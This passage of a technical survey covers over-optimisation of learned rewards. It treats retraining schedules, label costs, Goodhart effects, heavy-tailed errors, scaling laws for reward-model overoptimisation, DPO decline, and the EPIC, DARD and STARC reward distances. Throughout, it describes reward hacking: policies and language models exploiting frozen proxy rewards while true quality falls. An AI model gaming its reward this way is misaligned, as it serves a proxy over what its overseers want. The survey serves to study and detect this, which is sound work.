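The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable option, although it discards the previous round's progress. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to its answers becoming less random. Starting from a mixture of old and new policies gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the runs that had over-optimised badly.

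This seems to conflict with the Atari results, where agents continued training from round to round and recovered from temporary exploits. One possible reason is that the Atari reward changed 500 times during training, so agents had little time to settle into an exploit, whereas the language model's reward stayed fixed throughout each round. The tasks and algorithms also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

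### What the labels cost

In simple games, updating the reward takes little time or money. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 labels take about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, so their full schedule takes about nine hours. The labelled clips cover less than 1% of the agent's decisions. That is little work for avoiding the collapses in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

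Demonstrations further reduce the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, typically by half. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 preference labels, the lowest normalised score across the nine games was higher than the median score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

Choosing clips more cleverly has been less successful. Christiano and colleagues requested labels for the clips on which several reward networks disagreed most, which made performance worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found this method no better than choosing clips at random. A few targeted labels can still correct a reward when someone already knows what is wrong with it. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, two extra rankings corrected the Breakout reward.

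These estimates depend on clips that a person can judge in a few seconds. Comparing two long reports or two attempts at a household task takes much longer. Later rounds also help less. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the fourth round needed as many new labels as the first but improved the policy much less. A reward model that trains on all the old data also takes longer to train each time. Adversarial imitation doesn't need these labels, but it can need up to 25 million steps of practice on some simulated robots, according to Kostrikov and colleagues. Their more efficient version reduces this by a factor of about 10.

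Both Atari experiments reduced the number of labels needed by lowering the labelling rate as training went on. Under Ibarz and colleagues' schedule, the final rate is about an eleventh of the initial rate, so an exploit that appears late takes longer to correct. Once labelling stops, any further training uses a reward that is no longer updated.

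## How does the true return change as optimisation gets stronger?

When a policy trains on a frozen reward, the predicted return usually keeps rising. The true return may rise too, level off or fall. Researchers often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but it doesn't distinguish a true return that rises less than predicted from one that falls.

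The optimiser's curse alone can make a chosen policy's true return lower than predicted. Suppose the true gains of many possible policies over the starting policy and the network's errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A policy with a predicted gain of 4 then has an expected true gain of 2. The prediction could come from a true gain of 4 and no error, or from a true gain of 2 and an error of 2. The second combination is about 55 times as likely, because two fairly large values are much less rare than one very large value.

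Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula. If the true gain $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the errors have three times the variance of the true gains, a predicted gain of 4 yields a true gain of only 1 on average. The shortfall grows with the prediction, but a higher prediction still means a higher expected true gain. If this were the only effect, there would be no reason to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in their experiments, so they conclude that another effect must be involved.

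### When a few errors are enormous

One possible cause is heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such errors can cancel the whole benefit of optimisation, even when they are independent of the true value.

For example, suppose half of all outputs have a true value of 0 and half have a true value of 2, so the average is 1. The probability that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. If the threshold is a predicted value of 4, an output worth 2 needs an error above 2 to pass, which has a probability of 1/4. An output worth 0 needs an error above 4, which has a probability of 1/16. So 80% of the outputs that pass are worth 2, and the average true value of those that pass is 1.6. With a threshold of 10 the average falls to 1.22,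 and with a threshold of 100 it falls to 1.02. At a threshold of 100, every output that passes has an error above 98, and an output worth 2 is only about 4% more likely to pass than an output worth 0.

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average is above 1.99 at a threshold of 4 and approaches 2 as the threshold rises.

The theorem behind this example has three main conditions. The error must be independent of the true value. The error must also be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than having heavy tails and means that a very large sum of two errors almost always comes from just one of them. Finally, very high true values must be much rarer than equally large errors. Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to its original level as the threshold rises. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails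 and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

Developers of language models usually try to limit the damage by penalising KL divergence from the starting policy. KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become, averaged over the new policy's outputs. If the new policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave one time in 100, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

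Heavy tails can make this penalty ineffective too. Suppose the starting policy's predicted reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, so it exceeds 1,000 once in a million outputs. A new policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises the average predicted reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the starting policy. Predicted rewards above a million occur once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces those once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by more than 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy tails, some policy can always reach any chosen average predicted reward while keeping the KL divergence below any chosen positive limit. If the true value has light tails, such a small divergence leaves its average almost unchanged.

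The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to end with a large divergence, which would allow the true value to improve.

They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On text from a language model, the larger model's rewards looked approximately normal. On random strings, the smaller model's rewards also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found only extremely improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, but it found no sign that heavy tails explain the declines seen in practice.

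Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in practice depend on the true value. In their example, mediocre outputs have widely spread errors and all other outputs have none. The prediction is correct on average at every true value, but an extremely high prediction almost always belongs to a mediocre output with a large error, because excellent outputs are even rarer.

### When the good improvements run out

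The true return can also decline because no remaining change to the policy raises both the predicted and the true return. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the possible visitation distributions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. Any return is a linear function on this shape. An optimiser moves in the direction that raises the predicted return fastest until it hits a face, and then has to continue along it.

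Say an agent decides equally often whether to press button A and, separately, whether to press button B. Pressing A is worth 1 under both rewards. Pressing B is worth 1 under the learned reward but −0.5 under the true reward. The agent starts by pressing A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time. The optimiser raises both percentages at the same rate, because the learned reward values the buttons equally.

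| Stage | Presses A | Presses B | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| A reaches its limit | 100% | 70% | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| End of training | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The learned reward is wrong about B throughout. The true return still rises at first, because the gain from pressing A more often outweighs the loss from pressing B more often. Once the agent always presses A, further optimisation only makes it press B more often, so the true return falls.

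As training goes on, the path runs into more faces, and each one changes its direction. The predicted return rises less and less for the same amount of movement. According to Karwowski and colleagues, this makes the true return more likely to fall late in training, or when the angle between the learned and true rewards is large. The angle is zero when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

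To see how common declines are, they generated small grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones, and drew pairs of reward functions at random. They blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This percentage depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for reward networks trained on real data, whose errors may be far less random.

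Their explanation also leads to a rule for when to stop. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the learned and true rewards. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1}) - \hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \mu_{i+1} - \mu_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \hat R \rVert,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the visitation distribution of $\pi_i$, and $\lVert \hat R \rVert$ is the size of the learned reward, leaving out any part that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. The left-hand side is the gain in predicted return per unit of movement.

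In the example with two buttons, this gain drops to 71% of its initial value when A reaches its limit. A designer who is sure that the angle is at most 30° would continue, because 0.71 is above sin 30°, which is 0.5. A designer who allows for 72°, roughly the actual angle, would stop, because 0.71 is below sin 72°, which is 0.95. Stopping there keeps the true return at 0.65.

Stopping could also be a mistake. If button A were worth −0.5 and button B were worth 1, the angle would be the same, but continuing would raise the true return from 0.2 to 0.5. The rule must be safe for every reward within the angle, so it often stops too early. It prevented all declines in the experiments, but on average lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. If the designer's limit on the angle is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

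### Measuring the curve

Gao and colleagues made the founding measurements of over-optimisation in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, while the gold model scored its answers without influencing the training.

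They used two ways of optimising, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from $n$, the number of answers sampled per question:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy closely fitted these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

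The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 answers per question. The gain is back to zero at $d = 4$, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers per question.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the true return peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats and falls back to zero at about 55. Whatever the coefficients, the true return reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak under this formula, and at 4 times under the best-of-n formula. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

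Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. This makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards, although 16 nats is still well outside the range they tested.

The curves show averages over many questions, and the result for a single question can be erratic. One prompt was a riddle about something full of holes that still holds water. With 10 answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher learned score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge.

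A given gain in gold score, and its later loss, occurred at a much higher KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the learned score. A KL divergence of 10 nats can therefore be safe with one method and excessive with another, even with the same reward model.

They interpret the first coefficient, $a$, as partly reflecting the optimiser's curse. They expect the decline, which $b$ controls, to come mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

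### What changes the peak

Larger reward models did better. As their size increased, $b$ fell smoothly, while $a$ stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models were barely better than guessing, whatever their size. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

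Gao and colleagues compared language-model policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't over-optimise more. It started out better and gained less, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and gold scores was almost the same. This is reassuring, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

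In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training with a KL penalty gave a policy a higher learned score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. That can prevent the gold score from declining, but it doesn't make the learned reward more reliable during training. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

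Their formula also predicts the benefit of retraining the reward model as the policy changes. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to $d$, splitting the training into $k$ rounds increases the final gold reward by $b\,d \log k$. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,b\,d$, while going from three to four adds $0.29\,b\,d$. This agrees with the diminishing returns that Wolf and colleagues found.

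### Without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method for training a language model directly on preferences. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting policy. The logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and starting probabilities acts as an implicit reward. Over-optimisation may still occur, even though no reward model scores new answers during training.

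In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model near its starting point. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

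As the KL divergence grew, the win rate generally rose and then fell. With the loosest constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and then got worse. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to this decline, and showed little or none with the largest model.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as their formula, so the data confirm the hump without favouring a particular formula for it.

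Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to an under-constrained objective. The objective depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers, so both answers can become less probable during training as long as the rejected one loses more. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not be in the data. Penalising length didn't prevent over-optimisation. The accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate among models of the same size.

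### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no simple rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the possible answers have independent true rewards from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability $p$. The policy learns from $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or which answers the prompt will allow. If it can move at most $K$ nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards, its expected gain is at most

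$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate arguments. A policy limited to $K$ nats can't shift enough probability towards good answers to gain more than $s\sqrt{2K}$, even if every reward is known. The other limit comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which on average at most $2pM$ are admissible. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best admissible answer in the comparisons. The expected maximum of many normally distributed values grows very slowly with their number.

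If $s = 1$ and $K$ is large enough not to matter, raising $pM$ from 1,000 to 10,000 lifts the ceiling only from 3.9 to 4.5. Doubling the ceiling from 3.9 to 7.8 would take a $pM$ of about 8 trillion. The same formula suggests optimising to about 7.6 nats at a $pM$ of 1,000 and 9.9 nats at 10,000, so ten times as much data supports only 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and learned reward can come within a constant factor of this ceiling, with or without random labelling errors. The bound doesn't imply a decline, however. In this model, choosing an answer that the data provide no information about gives the same average reward as the starting policy, so needless optimisation wastes effort without lowering the average reward.

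Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. For each training set size, starting from 600 comparisons, they applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward. They also reweighted the same answers towards high learned rewards, as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

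With the smallest reward model and perfect labels, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in the best-of-n peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$, 80.3% for one in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Across all ten combinations of model size, labelling noise and optimisation method, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

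The experiments are strong evidence that gains diminish quickly, but much weaker evidence for the square root. Over this range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 and is almost a straight line in $\log M$. Tests could distinguish the two forms for the larger reward models with perfect labels, but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest model slightly better. The number of prompts also grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts.

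Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy or use human preferences. They chose the best amount of optimisation using the gold reward, which a designer couldn't see. The gold rewards for the prompts they examined weren't exactly normally distributed, but the curve still fitted well.

### When doing nothing is better

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a related model in which too much optimisation causes harm. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. They assume that a random policy achieves little but leaves a reasonably good situation intact, while a very capable agent that maximises an unrelated reward destroys it. For example, an untrained robot falls over, whereas a superintelligent one might rearrange the world to maximise an arbitrary function of its camera images.

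They then ask how much information about the true reward the learned one needs if full optimisation is to be safe. Let $v$ be the lowest acceptable value, and let $u$ be the value obtained by maximising the best unrelated reward, plus an allowance for its variability. Let $q$ be the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. The number of bits is at least

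$$\frac{1}{q}\left( v \log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u} \right).$$

With $v = 0.5$ and $u = 0.01$, the part in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the total is at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. The number is so large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent can reach, so the reward has to be right about a great many of them.

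The bound assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the amount of information required may still be enormous. The Atari results suggest that generalisation can sometimes reduce it much further. A ranking of 12 recordings contains at most 29 bits, yet Brown and colleagues' policies usually outscored the best recording. In those games, a simple rule predicts most of the reward, and a random player has little score to lose. The bound is more relevant to a capable agent controlling something valuable and complicated, such as a power grid, but nobody knows what $q$ would be in that setting.

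Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a learned reward that contains very little information can be useful if the agent optimises it only slightly, provided that some starting policies that look equally promising are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. The theorem shows that a suitable reward and amount of optimisation exist, but not how to find them.

### From text to games and robots

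The measured curves in this section all come from experiments on preferences over text, none of which learned a reward from demonstrations. The arguments about selection, heavy tails and the polytope of policies don't depend on where a reward came from, so they also apply to rewards learned from demonstrations. The overall pattern also appears outside text, as in the three Atari games where Ibarz and colleagues' agents exploited frozen rewards learned from demonstrations and preferences.

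The fitted coefficients and the positions of the peaks don't carry over from language models to Atari agents. A language model is already competent when optimisation starts, so its KL divergence measures the distance from sensible behaviour. An Atari agent may start from random play, and training is meant to move it far from that.

KL divergence also builds up over long tasks. A change of 0.01 nats per decision adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 decisions, even if it makes little difference to the game. But one unusual joystick move at the right moment may add only 3 nats and take the agent to screens that no recording contains.

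The amount of data is also harder to compare. Brown and colleagues' 6,000 pairs of excerpts all came from the same 12 recordings, so they aren't equivalent to 6,000 comparisons of separate answers. A designer who trains a robot on a reward learned from demonstrations has good reason to expect that the true return may peak, but can't use the language-model curves to predict when it will.

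## How can the gap be measured?

If the true reward is available, researchers can measure the gap for a given policy by running it and comparing the total learned reward with the total true reward. The result applies only to that policy, and further training will change the policy. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare the two reward functions directly.

The mean squared difference between the learned and true rewards is a poor measure of the gap. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying the true reward by a positive constant can make this error arbitrarily large without changing the ranking of policies. Potential-based shaping also adds to the error without changing which policy is best. Conversely, the error can be tiny when the ranking is completely reversed. For example, if breaking a brick is worth 0.01 under the true reward and −0.01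 under the learned one, the squared error is only 0.0004.

A common way to measure the gap is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its true return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this is slow, and that a bad policy may reflect a failure of the reinforcement learning algorithm instead of a bad reward. A policy can also perform well when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

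### Removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), requires no policy training. The researcher first chooses a distribution of transitions, for instance by recording a policy that acts at random. A transition consists of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. EPIC then converts both rewards to a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

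where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently at random. The formula adds the discounted average reward for transitions out of $s'$, subtracts the average for transitions out of $s$, and subtracts a constant.

To see why this removes shaping, suppose there are two equally likely states, X and Y, and the true reward is zero everywhere. The learned reward differs from it only by a potential of 10 at X. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learned reward is 9 for moving from Y to X, −10 for moving from X to Y, −1 for staying in X and 0 for staying in Y. Its average is −5.5 for transitions out of X, 4.5 for transitions out of Y, and −0.5 overall. The canonical reward for moving from Y to X is 9 + 0.9(−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9(−0.5) = 0, the same as the true reward.

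Next, EPIC computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over the chosen transitions, which ignores differences in scale. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, and opposite rewards are 1 apart.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of a policy that is optimal under the learned reward:

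$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the size of the true reward. The factor $K$ plays the same role as the earlier concentrability coefficient, in that neither optimal policy may make any transition more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the chosen distribution. The bound is very loose. With a reward of size 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a distance of 0.1 and the smallest possible $K$ of 1, it allows a regret of 160, while no policy can lose more than 200 if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

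EPIC's main practical advantage is speed. In a simple task with a point moving along a line, a rough version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards would have taken over four hours. Correlating the returns of whole episodes, as in the Atari plots, is also fast, but shaping can distort the result when episodes start in different states. In the same task, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 with that method and less than 0.001 with EPIC.

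### Retraining in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts true returns in PointMaze, where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in three ways. Regression fits a network directly to true reward values, which is possible only in an experiment. The preference method learns from a program's comparisons of short clips. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) learns from 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations, and they tested it with a reward that depends only on the state and with one that also depends on the action.

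They computed the distances on transitions from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. They then trained new policies on each finished reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns are averages over nine runs, except those of the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside | New policy | New policy, wall moved |
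|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.03 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.06 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the same AIRL rewards failed badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable for the transitions the first policy makes, but not for the different ones a new policy makes. They kept the best of five AIRL runs, which probably overstates how well the original policies usually do, but this can hardly explain a drop of more than 20 points. The frozen Atari rewards gave a similar result, so anyone who wants to reuse an adversarial reward should test it by training a new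 policy on it.

In both mazes, the distances separate the good rewards from the bad ones. They are less informative about how bad a reward is, since rewards with distances of 0.40 and 0.89 produced similar returns. The distance of 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of −0.60, so the canonical form of that learned reward tended to be higher where the canonical form of the true reward was lower.

### Robots that teleport

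Some of the distance that EPIC measures can be an artefact, because its canonical form pairs states at random and so uses the learned reward for transitions that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No reward network has been trained on such a transition, so its output there is likely to be arbitrary.

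Their distance, DARD, uses a simulator or a learned model of the environment to choose the next states. The canonical form becomes

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. In the last term, $S''$ may not be quite reachable from $S'$, but the two are at least close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

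Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in Reacher, the task with a two-jointed arm, and in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without being hit. These are the results on transitions from random behaviour, averaged over five runs:

| Task and source of the reward | DARD | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.03 | 0.69 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.11 | 0.70 | 10.8 |
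| Reacher, regression | 0.05 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.06 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. Both learned rewards for Bouncing Balls produced good policies, but EPIC places them almost as far from the true reward as unrelated rewards would be. Wulfe and colleagues deliberately chose network inputs that make impossible transitions a problem in this task. In Reacher, EPIC ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order.

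DARD ranks the reward functions correctly in both tasks, but its values are hard to interpret. A distance of 0.11 was harmless in Bouncing Balls, while a distance of 0.06 coincided with a loss of more than half the return in Reacher, so no single threshold for an acceptable distance would work for both.

EPIC evaluates impossible transitions because they might become possible after deployment. DARD suits environments whose dynamics will stay the same. It also needs neighbouring transitions to have clearly different rewards, because otherwise small errors in the learned reward dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly in PointMaze for this reason.

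### A distance that bounds the regret from both sides

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can be some distance apart under EPIC and still rank all policies identically in every environment, so a large EPIC distance doesn't imply a bad reward. A small distance doesn't guarantee a good policy either, because the regret bound is proportional to the size of the reward, which can be large even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same return. A regret that is small relative to the reward's size may then be most of the difference between those two returns.

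Their alternative, STARC, is a family of distances. One version starts by choosing any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and computing its value function $V$ under each reward. It then replaces the reward by

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big],$$

which is how much better an action is than the fixed policy's average behaviour in that state. This removes shaping, and it also removes the harmless differences that come from moving reward between possible next states. STARC then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between the two.

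Let $W$ be the largest true return that an agent can lose by switching to a policy with an equal or higher predicted return, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that

$$L\,d \le W \le U\,d,$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance, and $L$ and $U$ are positive constants that don't depend on the two rewards. The distance is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies identically. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Gleave and colleagues had remarked that no distance can bound the regret from below in arbitrary environments, because in some of them the agent's actions make no difference. STARC gets around this by applying to one environment at a time.

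In a test on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. The improvement is moderate, and random rewards may not resemble the errors of a trained network. The theorem also covers every pair of policies, including pairs that no realistic optimiser would move between, so a reward can be far from the true one and still produce a good policy.

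Estimates in larger environments are rough. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The correct distance is 0, but their estimate from samples was 0.90 out of a maximum of 2. They got 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but putting these numbers into the theorem would not give a useful bound.

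### Which transitions to compare

EPIC and DARD depend on the transitions the researcher chooses. STARC in its exact form depends only on the environment, but anyone who estimates it from samples must also choose a distribution.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show how much EPIC distance depends on the transitions used to compute it. Mirage equals the true reward in PointMaze except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.017 on transitions from random behaviour and 0.00005 on an expert's transitions. Both are smaller than the distance of any learned reward in the experiment, yet policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, about as bad as with the worst AIRL reward. The distance was large, at 0.397, only on a mixture of expert and random behaviour, because the expert's moves took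 the agent around the wall and the random ones took it off the direct path.

A bad choice of distribution can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random behaviour to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward scored 0.71 and the much worse AIRL reward for states and actions scored 0.56, where lower is better. They sensibly recommend a distribution that covers all plausible transitions, but in a large environment nobody can be sure that it does. Training a new policy on the reward is slower, but it did detect the mirage, so it makes sense to use both methods.

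### When there is no true reward to compare with

Outside experiments, the closest substitute for the true reward is often a second reward model trained on much more human data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the second model is within 0.1 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.2 of the second model, the learned reward is within 0.3 of the true one. Using this bound requires a separate estimate of the second model's distance from the true reward.

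Researchers can also compare learned rewards with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest training reward models by different methods or on different data and grouping similar ones. They expect larger groups to be more likely to be correct, since several methods produced similar results. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the models may share a mistake. For example, nearly all the sampled Seaquest rewards favoured doing nothing.

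### Looking inside the network

Saliency maps show which parts of the input affect the learned reward most. The gradient maps that Tien and colleagues used are one kind. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) also describes a second kind, made by covering regions of the image and recording how the reward changes. In one gridworld, the maps showed that the learned reward depended mainly on the image after a move and hardly at all on the image before it.

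Such a map is a good source of guesses about what a network has learned, which the researchers test with images they make by hand. In Breakout, for example, one could remove bricks from a screen without changing anything else, to test whether the network's predicted reward depends on cleared bricks or on something that usually accompanies them. These images take longer to make than the maps, and each can test only a guess that someone has already thought of.

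Saliency maps can easily miss an error that appears only in unfamiliar states. In the feeding example, the true and learned rewards are identical in front of the mouth, so a map made from the recordings would look right. The error would show only in a map of states where the spoon is past the mouth.

Another option is to use a reward that people can read. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) mentions earlier work that learned rewards as decision trees, or trained a tree to imitate a reward network, but says this can make the reward perform worse. A tree that imitates a network may also differ from it in the states where the network is wrong.

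### Deliberately bad policies

A designer can test a learned reward without knowing the true reward by writing a few simple policies that are clearly bad, such as doing nothing, acting at random, repeating one action or ending the episode at once, and computing their predicted returns. If any of them outranks a competent policy, the learned reward is faulty. The test takes so little effort that there is no good reason to skip it. The learned reward for Beam Rider failed it by ranking a player that never touched the joystick above a competent one.

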